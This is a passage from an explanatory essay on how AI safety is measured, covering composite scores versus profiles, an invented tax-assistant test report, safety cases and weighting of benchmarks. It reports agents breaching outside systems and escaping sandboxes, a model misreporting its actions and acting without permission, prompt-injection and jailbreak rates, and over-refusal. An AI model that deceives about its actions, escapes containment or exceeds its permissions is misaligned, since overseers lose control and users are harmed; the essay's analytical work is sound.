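**Untested areas.** A missing result must not look like a good one. A model with results for eight of the 17 benchmarks on a tracker may perform very well or very badly on the other nine. The report should list the hazards, languages and kinds of use that nobody tested, and place the list close enough to the results that readers will see it.

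### A sample report

The following report concerns an invented assistant that answers questions for a tax office. The numbers are made up, but the intervals are calculated from them. The assistant meets a floor only if the upper end of the interval is no higher than the maximum rate.

**System:** Assistant X, version 3.1, tested 2–13 November 2026.

The system is configured with the tax office's system prompt, the supplier's filters and the lowest reasoning setting. It has permission to read the logged-in taxpayer's file, but not to change it or send messages.

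**Verdict:** not eligible, because of leaks of personal data.

| Hazard | Failures and 95% interval | Attack effort | Maximum rate | Floor met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks another taxpayer's data | 4 of 1,000 conversations: 0.4% (0.2–1.0%) | Amateur, 10 messages | 0.5% | No |
| Helps with chemical or biological weapons | 3 of 600 requests: 0.5% (0.2–1.5%) | Expert, 20 tries per request | 2% | Yes |
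| Obeys instructions hidden in a document | 24 of 400 tasks: 6.0% (4.1–8.8%) | Specialist, 15 attacks per task | 10% | Yes |
| Responds badly to a mention of suicide | 10 of 500 conversations: 2.0% (1.1–3.6%) | None | 5% | Yes |
| Gives false advice that could cost money | 45 of 900 questions: 5.0% (3.8–6.6%) | None | None set | – |
| Refuses a harmless request | 32 of 800 requests: 4.0% (2.8–5.6%) | None | None set | – |

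**Not tested:** languages other than English; voice and images; unequal treatment of different groups of taxpayers; conversations longer than 20 messages; any later version.

The measured leak rate of 0.4% is below the maximum, but the data are compatible with a rate twice the maximum. If 0.4% is the true rate, the supplier would need about 20,000 test conversations to meet the floor, so it would probably do better to fix the leak.

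Suppose a rival leaks nothing in 1,000 conversations, which meets the floor, but answers 6% of questions falsely and refuses 9% of harmless requests. It obeys hidden instructions in 6.5% of tasks, responds badly to 2.4% of mentions of suicide, and matches Assistant X on weapons. Its average over the six rows is 4.1%, compared with 3.0% for Assistant X. Assistant X therefore ranks higher on a plain average, even though it may expose people's tax records and the rival ranks higher when both are judged by the floors.

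The official could reasonably disagree with the floors. If she thinks a 1% leak rate is tolerable, she can see that Assistant X would just about qualify and that its other results are mostly better.

### Do readers average the profile anyway?

A defender of the single score can object that most people will never read such a table closely. They will average the rows in their heads, or pick one. If so, they will weight the measures less carefully than the publisher would have.

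A plain average of benchmarks would set the weights carelessly, because each topic would count in proportion to the number of tests written for it. If six (an invented number) of 17 benchmarks concerned bias, bias would get 35% of the weight. Missing results would make this worse, since the average for one model might cover 16 tests and the average for another only eight.

News coverage of the tracker gives some support to the fear that people will pick out single rows. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* promised readers a list of the most honest models and based it on reward-hacking rates. These rates measure cheating on tasks, which is related to dishonesty, but they are only one of the tracker's 17 measures and do not test whether a chatbot tells users the truth.

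Health care offers better evidence, because American governments have published ratings of hospitals and nursing homes for decades. Pennsylvania published a report on death rates from heart bypass surgery by hospital and surgeon. In 1998 the health researchers Eric Schneider and Arnold Epstein described a survey of 474 bypass patients there. Only 12% had known about the report before their operation, and fewer than 1% both knew the correct rating of their surgeon or hospital and said it had much influence on their choice.

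A simple summary can influence people who do not respond to detailed results. The US government had published separate quality measures for nursing homes since 2002, but research found that consumers responded little to them. In December 2008 the government added an overall rating of one to five stars. Rachel Werner, Tamara Konetzka and Daniel Polsky found in 2016 that, after this change, one-star homes typically lost about 8% of their market share and five-star homes gained more than 6%. This is strong evidence that a summary changes behaviour, but weaker evidence that people chose better, because that depends on whether the stars reflected the care each resident needed.

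How a profile presents its results also matters. In experiments that Ellen Peters and colleagues published in 2007, people understood hospital comparisons better, and more often chose the better hospital, when they saw less information or the layout made the important measures easier to judge. A designer can therefore show first whether the system meets the floors, then the few rows that matter most for the reader's purpose, and put the rest on a later page.

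Single scores also let people pick a flattering result, because different publishers produce different scores. In 2015 Matthew Austin and colleagues compared four national rating systems for American hospitals. No hospital was a high performer in all four, and only 10% of the 844 that were high performers in one were also high performers in another. A hospital could therefore advertise whichever rating favoured it.

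These studies concern patients and families, who are often rushed and frightened when they choose. An official buying software for a tax office has more time and perhaps a technical adviser, so she may make better use of a table. A member of the public choosing a chatbot is more like the patients and will probably want a summary.

The two designs can be combined. American hospitals also have an overall star rating, in which safety counts for 22% and good results elsewhere can make up for poor safety. The government decided that hospitals in the worst quarter for safety could get at most four stars in 2026 and would lose a star from 2027. Patients still see only one rating, but these rules limit how much other results can make up for poor safety. The limit is weak, since an unsafe hospital can still get four stars.

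## The case that safety does not belong to the model alone

The sample report on Assistant X describes an assistant that cannot send messages. If the tax office later let it send email, it might still obey hidden instructions in 6% of tasks, below the maximum of 10%, but a stranger could now use those instructions to have someone's tax details sent to him. Critics of model-level scores think such cases are normal. They argue that harm depends on who uses a model, with which tools and behind which safeguards, so neither a number nor a profile attached to the model can describe its safety.

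### Requests that don't reveal their purpose

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, made this case mainly about misuse. Their best example is phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into opening a harmful link or attachment. An email that asks someone to open an attachment before a deadline is ordinary in itself. The harm comes from the attachment, which the model is not given, so the only way to make a model refuse all phishing emails is to make it refuse to write emails at all.

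Other misuse follows the same pattern. Most of a bioterrorist's questions would be about synthetic biology in general. A propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context himself. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research that found true but misleading social media posts increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones.

In cases like these, the defences around the model can matter more than its refusals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model writes 10,000 phishing emails, a scanner stops 99% of them, and 2% of the people who receive the rest are deceived. That makes two victims. If the scanner stops only 90%, the same model produces twenty victims.

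Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences against misuse to be outside the model. They also want assessors to estimate marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what people can already do without it. With other researchers, they judged that open models added little risk when used to find software flaws automatically, but substantial risk when used to make sexual images of people without their consent. The first judgment is probably out of date, since OpenAI now rates its best models Critical for cybersecurity. A judgment of marginal risk can become outdated even if the model it concerned hasn't changed, which supports their view.

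They allow a few exceptions. Child sexual abuse material is harmful however it is used, so a model should refuse to produce it. They first listed non-consensual sexual images as another exception, but withdrew this after a reader pointed out that a model can't detect whether the person consented. Many developers still make their models refuse all nude images, because this blocks a tolerable number of harmless requests. Refusing to write any emails would block too many.

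In *AI Safety Is a Category Error*, the blogger jsnover goes further and describes a system that can output only "HotDog" or "Not HotDog". However clever the model inside, the system can only classify pictures, and its safety comes from the engineer who restricted the outputs. This argument is convincing for a system with one narrow job. But people buy general-purpose agents because their outputs are not restricted in this way, so engineers have to rely more on how the model behaves.

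### One model in several configurations

The Artificial Analysis Safety Index tests closed models through the developer's service and open-weight models without safety classifiers, so differences in filtering can affect its ranking. Suppose closed model A refuses 80% of harmful requests by itself and its developer's filter blocks 90% of the rest, so testers record a refusal rate of 98%. Open-weight model B refuses 90% by itself and has no filter, so it ranks lower. If a buyer adds an equally effective filter to B, its rate rises to 99%.

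The published order would be right for someone worried about criminals downloading B, because the criminals would leave out the filter, but wrong for a tax office that planned to run B behind its own filter.

Testing every configuration is impractical. With three filters, four sets of tools and two kinds of monitoring, each model has 24 configurations, so the 56 models on the index would need 1,344 sets of tests. A buyer also has to choose a model before building a system around it. Critics of model-level scores have no good substitute at that stage, except perhaps results for a few common configurations.

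OpenAI has reported a fairly direct test of how much the configuration matters. Using the same model but better monitoring, it replayed a small set of internal tasks in which the model had taken actions its users did not want. The new safeguards caught considerably more of these actions, though some improvement was likely because OpenAI had picked tasks on which the old safeguards did badly. OpenAI judged the actions that the new safeguards missed to be of low severity.

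Safeguards also depend on money and staff. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI's monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. When an alert suggests a serious violation, employees have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they should pause the activity. If the company cut the monitoring budget or left the night shift unstaffed, no test of the model would detect the change.

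David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he resigned, thinks the main problem is the companies' culture. He wants AI laboratories to have redundant safeguards like those of nuclear plants and busy airports, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*.

### Agents that reached outside systems

In 2026, AI agents repeatedly reached computer systems outside their tests or training tasks. An unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. In September, another OpenAI agent got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot.

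Artificial Analysis introduced its index by citing recent incidents in which models pursued their goals persistently and caused harmful side effects. But a refusal score measures how a model responds to harmful requests. In these incidents, the agents had other goals and went outside their bounds to pursue them. A model could refuse every request to attack a company and still attack one to finish a permitted task.

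The Free Press Journal describes models as able to carry out cyberattacks particularly when developers lower the safeguards. A refusal score for the version that customers use would describe a different configuration. Such a score might otherwise have had some value as a warning, since a model that readily helps strangers with cyberattacks probably has few restraints against them.

A better measure would be how often agents try to leave the sandbox, the closed test environment meant to contain them, though even this would not give the number of incidents. Suppose an agent tries in 1% of runs and the sandbox fails to stop one attempt in a hundred. In 50,000 runs, five agents would get out, compared with 500 if there were no sandbox. The sandbox's failure rate also depends on the model, because a more capable agent may find gaps that a weaker one would miss. OpenAI therefore has teams of its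 strongest models try to break out of its sandboxes, which tests the model and the sandbox together.

### What a safety case contains

Engineers in other industries account for context by writing a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A NASA study, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016), traces the method to Britain in the 1970s. A government committee had found that detailed safety rules encouraged people to comply without thinking and were often out of date by the time they took effect. Britain instead required operators to assess their own hazards and justify their precautions. It later extended the method to offshore oil and gas installations and to railways.

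A small part of a safety case for Assistant X might contain the following:

- The claim is that no uploaded document can make the assistant send personal data to an outsider.
- The argument is that hidden instructions sometimes work, but the assistant has no tool for sending anything and replies only to the taxpayer who is logged in.
- The evidence is the list of permissions, a review of the server's settings, and a test in which specialists tried to get data out.
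- The stated use is answering taxpayers' questions with version 3.1 and its present permissions.

This safety case can hold even though the assistant obeys hidden instructions in 6% of tasks, but it fails as soon as the office adds email access. If 200 attackers a month then made the same effort as the testers, about 12 would succeed. The sample profile also lists the assistant's permissions, so a careful reader would realise that the profile no longer applied, but only the safety case explains why the lack of email access had mattered.

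A developer needs a different safety case for each kind of release. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) notes, for example, that a company may publish a model's weights or allow access only through its own service. Monitoring by the company can be part of the argument when access is only through its service, but not when the weights are published.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) discusses several kinds of argument that an AI system will not cause a catastrophe. A developer can argue that the system is unable to cause one, that control measures are strong enough to prevent it, or that the system is trustworthy although it has the ability. Benchmarks of the model provide evidence mostly about inability and trustworthiness, and much less about whether the controls work.

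### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to have structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" for these documents and acknowledged that making such cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard.

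The documents would cover how training shapes the model's behaviour, how the sandbox contains it and how monitors watch it. In *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, 卜 describes how the documents are then reviewed. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissent, which the training team must answer. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. If a discovery, such as a security flaw, may invalidate the case, the company must be ready to pause every run that depends on that case.

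A safety case identifies the assumptions that would invalidate it if they proved false. A benchmark score includes no such conditions, so a score of 0.9 stays the same even after someone finds a flaw in the sandbox.

The proposal covers only reinforcement learning, not the use of the finished model, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thinks it would be a large improvement but not a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He objects that it does not count attempted misbehaviour as an incident if a safeguard prevents it. This also matters for measurement, because a company that counted only successful escapes could record fewer incidents after improving its sandbox, even if its models tried to escape more often.

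By November, OpenAI was using safety cases and had engaged four outside assessors to examine related questions. One of them, Apollo Research, will test four claims about subversion, in which a model covertly works against its developer. The claims, as thezvi lists them in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, are that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not draw it out, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo may publish unfavourable findings, although OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence.

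OpenAI's leaders have also suggested that companies should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set level of capability. They favour defining these levels by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, combined with other evaluations (InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026)). A number would then help determine when a company must demonstrate its safeguards, but it would not measure safety itself. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning.

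### Can a safety case have a confidence score?

Anyone who has to act on the verdict of a safety case will want to know how far to trust it. Some researchers use the strength of each piece of evidence to calculate the probability that the main claim is true. Graydon and Holloway examined twelve techniques for doing this and, for nine of them, found examples that gave implausible results. Two of the other three had no worked example that Graydon and Holloway could reproduce, and the third had an example unsuitable for the purpose.

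One common fault was that the calculation could hide missing or unfavourable evidence. In an invented example, engineers argue that they have dealt with all 21 hazards. They have complete confidence about 20 and none about the last. A plain average gives 95%, although one hazard may be uncontrolled. The result can also depend on how finely the analyst divides the hazards. If the analyst groups the first 20 into two, the average falls to 67% on the same evidence.

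The evidence for the techniques was weak. One team had 31 master's students judge pieces of argument, but used their answers both to set up the technique and to test it. Another team asked 21 safety experts whether its technique would make assessments more accurate, and 13 agreed. Graydon and Holloway object that the experts had no data on accuracy to judge from. They conclude that such techniques need more validation before anyone recommends them for deciding whether to put a critical system into service, but they do not claim that no technique could work.

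Later researchers have tried to avoid these faults. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, consider it natural to ask how much confidence a case provides. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies a method from the same approach, called the sum of doubts, to AI. If a claim requires several subclaims to be true, and *pᵢ* is the probability of each, then the probability that all are true is at least

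1 − Σ(1 − *pᵢ*).

This holds whether or not the subclaims are independent. In the example with 21 hazards, the doubt about the last one is 100%, so the guaranteed confidence is zero and the gap is obvious. But the method can be too pessimistic to be useful. With 95% confidence about each of the 21 hazards, the doubts add up to 105% and the guaranteed confidence is again zero. The probabilities also come largely from experts' judgment, which the arithmetic can't improve.

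Even a correct confidence score is easy to misread as a measure of risk. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that a system's yearly chance of causing a disaster is at most 1 in 10,000, and thinks that if this is wrong the chance is 1 in 100. The overall chance could then be as high as

0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0006,

or 6 in 10,000. Most of it comes from the possibility that the safety case is mistaken.

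### What travels with the model

A defender of model-level measurement can accept all this and still say that a model carries some dispositions into every use. In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its surroundings, and that ruling out either altogether is unhelpful. This is a claim about where to intervene, and it does not imply that a model's overall safety can be measured. For example, a developer can sensibly train a model to lie less without being able to say how safe it is overall.

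GPT-6.1 Astra had dispositions worth measuring. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about which actions it had taken. It also went ahead without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools when this might be unsafe. OpenAI decided not to release it. An agent that misreports its actions is a problem in a bank, a hospital or a tax office, so the company could tell that the model had become worse without knowing who the customer would be.

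Some of a model's dispositions also determine how well the safeguards work. OpenAI measures monitorability, or how reliably monitors can detect bad behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to catch than one that leaves it out, so an engineer can't predict how well a monitor will work without measuring the model.

The case for testing the model by itself is even stronger for open-weight models. The download does not include the developer's filters and monitoring, so a test without them comes closest to testing what every user receives.

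Narayanan and Kapoor say that training models to behave well is not useless, and neither is red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. They consider their argument less forceful for failures such as bias and reward hacking, and think it makes sense to study how often models give false answers about elections.

A measured disposition may still be stronger in some configurations than in others, as the HarmBench scores were when testers added attack text. If the models still rank in the same order across many configurations, a buyer can use that ranking to choose a model, even though none of the scores predicts the failure rate in her own office.

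How much she needs such a score depends on what else protects her. OpenAI relies heavily on sandboxes during training, when it is less certain how a model will behave, and says the model's own behaviour matters more as the model gains access to more things. By the same reasoning, the tax office should care more about how Assistant X tends to behave once it can send email.

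## Whether different harms can be put on one scale

A tax office that has decided what its assistant may do, and has tested it in that configuration, still has a separate failure rate for each hazard. To combine these rates into one figure, someone has to decide how many wrong answers about tax are as bad as one leaked file, or as one answer that helps a poisoner. Every composite index contains such weights, even if its publisher never thought about them.

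### Weights and compensation

Suppose two invented systems take the same tests on four hazards. The table gives the percentage of safe responses.

| System | Hazard 1 | Hazard 2 | Hazard 3 | Hazard 4 | Mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven | 99 | 99 | 99 | 79 | 94 | 93.6 | 79 |
| Even | 94 | 94 | 94 | 94 | 94 | 94.0 | 94 |

The simplest way to combine the results is a weighted mean,

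*w*₁*q*₁ + *w*₂*q*₂ + … + *wₖqₖ*,

where each *q* is a result, each *w* is its weight, and the weights add up to 1. With equal weights, both systems score 94. The uneven system's five extra points on each of the first three hazards make up for the 15 points it lacks on the fourth. This is compensation, and a weighted mean allows it at a fixed rate. If one hazard has twice the weight of another, a point on the first always offsets two points on the second.

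Equal weights are right only if a failure does the same harm on every hazard and every kind of request is equally common. Suppose instead that the fourth hazard is help with weapons, and that a failure there does 100 times as much harm as any other. Requests of each kind are still equally common. Counting an ordinary failure as 1, the expected loss from one request of each kind is

0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.21 × 100 = 21.03

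for the uneven system, and

0.06 + 0.06 + 0.06 + 0.06 × 100 = 6.18

for the even one. The even system does less than a third of the harm, although the plain means are equal.

A weighted mean can reproduce this order. If the fourth hazard has a weight of 100/103 and the others 1/103 each, the uneven system scores 79.6 and the even one 94. In general, a weighted mean of failure rates ranks systems by expected loss if each weight is proportional to severity times exposure. A composite index and a risk metric can therefore be the same calculation in different units.

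Exposure matters as much as severity here. If people ask for help with weapons once for every thousand requests of each other kind, the fourth hazard's weight falls from 100 to 0.1 relative to the others. The expected losses are then 0.051 for the uneven system and 0.186 for the even one, so the uneven system is safer. A publisher who sets weights by severity alone implicitly assumes that all kinds of request are equally common.

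*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proves that no set of positive weights can guarantee that the system with the better score is also better on the hazard that matters most. A system with perfect results except for a zero on the critical hazard, which has weight *w*, scores 1 − *w*, so it beats any system that scores slightly less than 1 − *w* on every hazard. With twelve equally weighted hazards, as in AILuminate, a system that answered every request about weapons and failed on nothing else would score 91.7% and beat a system that was safe 91% of the time on every hazard. The paper concludes that composite scores can still be used to rank systems, but only after each system has met a floor of essential requirements.

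The proof uses an extreme system, but milder cases occur in practice. Gao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeRBench*, gave 1,128 harmful queries to 19 models that reason in writing before they answer. Four indicators measure risk exposure, such as how harmful and how practicable the answer is. Six measure what they call safety awareness, such as whether the model recognises bad intentions. The overall score is

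0.5 × (1 − exposure + awareness).

Qwen3-32B did better than the smaller Qwen3-14B on all four exposure indicators. Qwen3-14B still ranks higher overall, by 71.0 to 69.8, because its awareness score is nine points better. That order depends on one awareness indicator, "risk reduction", on which Qwen3-14B scored 80.5 and Qwen3-32B scored 36.6. Without it, Qwen3-32B would lead by 71.8 to 69.5.

The structure of the formula also fixes the weights. The four exposure indicators share half of the total, so each counts for an eighth, while each of the six awareness indicators counts for a twelfth. One of the six, "response complexity", rises with the length of the response, so a longer response raises the safety score. This indicator has two thirds as much weight as the harmfulness of the final answer.

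### Do other formulas solve the problem?

A designer who wants good results on some hazards to offset bad results on others less can use the geometric mean, which multiplies the *k* results and takes the *k*th root. A zero on any hazard then makes the whole score zero. But for systems that are mostly safe, the geometric mean is close to the ordinary mean. In the invented example, the even system scores only 0.4 points higher than the uneven one. At the uneven system's results, a small gain on the fourth hazard raises the score only about 1.25 times (99/79) as much as the same gain on another hazard.

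The geometric mean can also rank systems differently depending on whether the designer counts failures or safe responses. The uneven system's failure rates are 1, 1, 1 and 21%, which have a geometric mean of 2.1%. The even system's is 6%. By this measure the uneven system looks much safer, although the test results have not changed. The ordinary mean gives the same order either way.

If a system's overall score is its lowest score in any area, strong results in other areas can't compensate for a weak one. Scoring this way can reorder real systems considerably. In the results of Contreras (2026), *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models*, GPT 4.1 came fourth on a plain mean over ten areas of safety, with 85.5%, and Grok 3 came thirteenth, with 68.7%. But GPT 4.1's lowest score was 31.8% and Grok 3's was 40.9%, so Grok 3 would rank above GPT 4.1 if systems were ranked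 by their lowest score.

This is weak evidence that Grok 3 was safer in any sense. The two percentages correspond to 7 and 9 safe responses out of 22, so ranking by the minimum would reverse the order because of a difference of two responses. No model scored above 45.5% on privacy and impersonation, so no model's minimum can exceed that figure. Contreras acknowledges that developers may deliberately allow some impersonation of public figures because they regard it as satire.

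The geometric mean and the minimum have a more serious fault. Both penalise a system's weakest result however minor the hazard, so they can't replace a judgment about severity. If the fourth hazard in the invented example were mild rudeness, both formulas would still rank the even system higher, although it fails six times as often on the three hazards that matter.

### How rescaling can reverse a ranking

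Results in different units need a common scale before anyone can average them. One method, min-max normalisation, gives the worst system tested a 0 and the best a 1, and places the rest proportionally in between. Each system's score therefore depends on which other systems were tested.

In the following example, four invented systems take two tests where a higher score is better. The last two columns give the average of the rescaled results, first with only P, Q and R in the pool, and then with S added.

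| System | Test 1 | Test 2 | Score without S | Score with S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90 | 60 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Q | 80 | 75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| R | 70 | 50 | 0 | 0.33 |
| S | 85 | 0 | – | 0.38 |

Adding S, a very bad system that no one would consider buying, moves P ahead of Q, although neither of these two good systems has changed. Without S, results on the second test range from 50 to 75, so Q's 15-point advantage there is worth 15/25, or 0.6. With S, the range is 75 points, and the same advantage is worth 0.2. P's advantage on the first test is worth 0.5 in both cases.

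A composite in Pal (2026), *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, shows how much a real score can depend on the pool. It is the geometric mean of four results for twelve models, each rescaled so that the best model gets 100 and the worst gets 0:

- the attack success rate when known jailbreak text (wording meant to get round a model's safeguards) surrounds the request;
- the share of confused replies, which neither clearly refuse nor clearly comply;
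- the uplift, or how far the jailbreak text raises the success rate above that of plain requests;
- the gap between success rates for cybercrime and for topics close to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Llama-3.2-1B scores about 20. Removing Qwen2.5-0.5B, the weakest model in the pool, would make Llama-3.2-1B the worst on attack success and lower its score to 0.

The fourth component can also raise a model's score when the model becomes less safe. Llama-3.1-70B complies with 21.4% of the disguised cybercrime requests but only 10.2% of the weapons-related ones. If its weapons rate rose to 21.4% and nothing else changed, the gap would vanish and its composite would increase from 84 to about 90. Pal offers the composite only as a description for readers who want one number, and says it is not a calibrated metric.

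A publisher can prevent the reversals by fixing the ends of each scale in advance. Choosing those ends still takes judgment, because the length of a scale works like a weight. If the scale runs from 0 to 10% failures for weapons and from 0 to 50% for insults, each percentage point on weapons counts five times as much as one on insults.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

To avoid putting scores on a common scale, a designer could average each system's ranks across the tests, but adding another system can then change how the existing ones compare. Among P, Q and R, P ranks first on the first test and second on the second, while Q ranks second and first, so they tie with an average rank of 1.5. Adding S pushes Q down to third on the first test, so Q's average rank becomes 2 and P leads.

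Majority voting among the tests has a different defect. Suppose three systems have these rankings:

- on weapons, X is safest, then Y, then Z;
- on fraud, Y is safest, then Z, then X;
- on self-harm, Z is safest, then X, then Y.

System X beats system Y on two of three tests, Y beats system Z on two, and Z beats X on two, so no system comes first.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that every such rule has some fault of this sort. He was writing about voters and candidates, but the theorem applies equally to tests and systems. If there are at least three systems and at least two tests, no rule can turn every possible set of rankings into a consistent overall ranking while meeting three conditions:

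- If every test ranks one system above another, so does the overall ranking.
- The overall order of two systems depends only on how each test orders those two.
- No single test settles the order of every pair regardless of the others.

The theorem applies only to rules that use rankings alone. It does not rule out every fair composite, though people sometimes read it that way. Expected loss also uses the size of each difference, and adding S to the pool cannot change the expected loss from P or Q.

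The third condition is also less compelling for tests than for voters. It is unfair for one voter to dictate the result, but a buyer might reasonably let the weapons test decide and use the other tests only to break ties.

The economist Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that Arrow's impossibility result still holds when the size of the differences on each test is known, if differences on one test cannot be compared with differences on another. A 5% failure rate on insults and a 5% failure rate on nerve agents are not equal amounts of harm, even though both are percentages. Estimates of severity and exposure make the two comparable, so Arrow's theorem is a reason to make those estimates rather than to give up on combining results.

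### The OECD's advice

The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators*, published in 2008 by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, deals mainly with indexes that compare countries, but AI safety indexes raise the same problems. It advises designers to define what they want to measure before choosing indicators, and to examine missing data and correlations before rescaling, weighting and combining the results. It also advises them to test how much the ranking changes when they vary their choices, and to let readers trace the total back to its parts.

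The handbook treats weights as value judgments, even when a statistical method produces them. It also warns that the weights in a weighted mean determine how much a better score on one measure can offset a worse score on another. Designers who set weights to express importance may not realise how much offsetting they have allowed.

*Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026), a survey of laws on misinformation, follows some of this advice. Its index of government powers gives 1 point for coverage, 1 for powers to require corrections, 2 for removing content, 3 for fines and 5 for imprisonment. Weighting every power equally produced the same overall regional pattern, with the highest averages in Africa and the Asia-Pacific.

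The position of a single country can still depend on the weights. A hypothetical country with the first three powers scores 4, while one with only coverage and imprisonment scores 6. If each power counts as 1, the first scores 3 and the second scores 2. The survey therefore recommends the index for broad comparison, not precise ranking. Publishers of AI safety indexes could report the same check with very little extra work.

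Missing data are a more serious problem for AI. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) collects seven public indicators for ten models, covering capability, resistance to attack, sycophancy, privacy, transparency and ease of auditing. It flags 13 of the 70 values as estimates. A second table, which records how directly each value came from its source, marks 27 as estimates, including the result after 100 attack attempts for eight models.

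A single estimated score can determine which of two models ranks higher. GPT-5.3 leads Gemini 3 by 0.705 to 0.687 on the unweighted mean of the six indicators other than capability. If GPT-5.3's estimated resistance to 100 attempts were 0.28 instead of 0.40, Gemini 3 would lead.

The six indicators also describe different kinds of thing. Claude Opus 4.5 has the highest mean partly because it gets full marks for auditing, which concerns what outsiders can check rather than how the model behaves. Llama 4 has the best figure for resisting 100 attempts, though the second table marks that figure as an estimate. Ulurmak and Kurban say the table is not a ranking. They want behaviour and disclosure reported separately, and any weights justified by the decision at hand.

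The handbook recommends examining correlations to avoid double counting, and Pal's composite is a clear case of it. Across the twelve models, uplift and attack success have a correlation of 0.996, where 1 would mean that they rise and fall exactly together. As Pal points out, attack success therefore has about half the weight instead of a quarter.

Two tests can correlate strongly without counting the same harm twice. If models that help with fraud also tend to help with poisoning, tests for the two may correlate strongly, but the harms have different victims, so dropping either test would leave out real harm. Uplift, by contrast, largely counts the same failures as attack success, because it is attack success minus the success rate of plain requests.

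### Do safety tests measure one thing?

If models ranked in the same order on every hazard, any positive weights would produce that same order overall. Researchers have tested how closely actual results match this pattern, and their findings are mixed.

In *Beyond Binary Labels*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) used the DiagSafe benchmark, from Tencent and Beijing Normal University, to compare open-weight models. They picked three with nearly equal overall rates of unsafe responses, from 18.6% to 20.9%. On radiological and nuclear topics, the three models' rates ranged from 11.6% to 26.0%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the lowest rate of the three for the broader category that includes chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but the highest for suicide and self-harm.

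Broad categories can hide differences too. The three models were within 0.3 percentage points of each other on crime and violence, but 8.3 points apart on animal welfare, which is part of that category.

Some of the nuclear gap may be due to chance. DiagSafe has 3,489 prompts in 34 categories at this level, or about 100 each. With 100 prompts, standard 95% intervals would be roughly 7–19% for the best of the three models and 18–35% for the worst. Li and colleagues also selected the category because it had the largest gap, and the largest of many gaps is usually an overestimate. Even so, a buyer who relied on the overall rates would not know that the models might differ on nuclear topics.

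Larger studies use item response theory, a method from educational testing that treats each prompt as an exam question. The probability that a model passes is

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*))),

where θ is the model's ability, *b* is the difficulty of the prompt and *a* is how sharply the prompt separates better models from worse ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty passes half the time. If *a* is 2, a model one unit better passes 88% of the time.

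In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) estimated the abilities of 134 models on eight safety benchmarks and looked for a smaller number of underlying factors that would explain the differences between the models. A single factor explained 47% of the variance and fitted badly. Three factors explained 77%: how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. Strictness and truthfulness were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.01.

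Scores on HarmBench and another refusal test were negatively correlated (−0.67 to −0.77) with scores on a test of answering harmless requests. Averaging the two kinds of score will make very different models look alike. If each kind of score has a standard deviation of 10 points and their correlation is −0.7, the average has a standard deviation of only about 4.

*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), which analysed the models on HELM Safety, found that even HarmBench results were best treated as three dimensions: responses to ordinary harmful requests, to requests with added context, and to requests for copyrighted text. Copyright had the weakest links with the other subjects. This seems natural, since a model that recites song lyrics is not obviously more likely to explain how to make a bomb.

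*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) reached the opposite conclusion about MultiJail, a set of harmful requests in several languages. The leading factor was more than seven times as strong as the next, which suggests that models refuse very different harms through a shared mechanism.

The findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies tested different things. MultiJail consists of harmful requests, so it mostly tests refusal, and a common tendency to refuse would show up as one strong factor. The study of eight benchmarks also included truthfulness and over-refusal, which a tendency to refuse does not improve and may worsen. There is therefore some statistical support for a single score for refusing plainly harmful requests, but much less for one covering safety as a whole.

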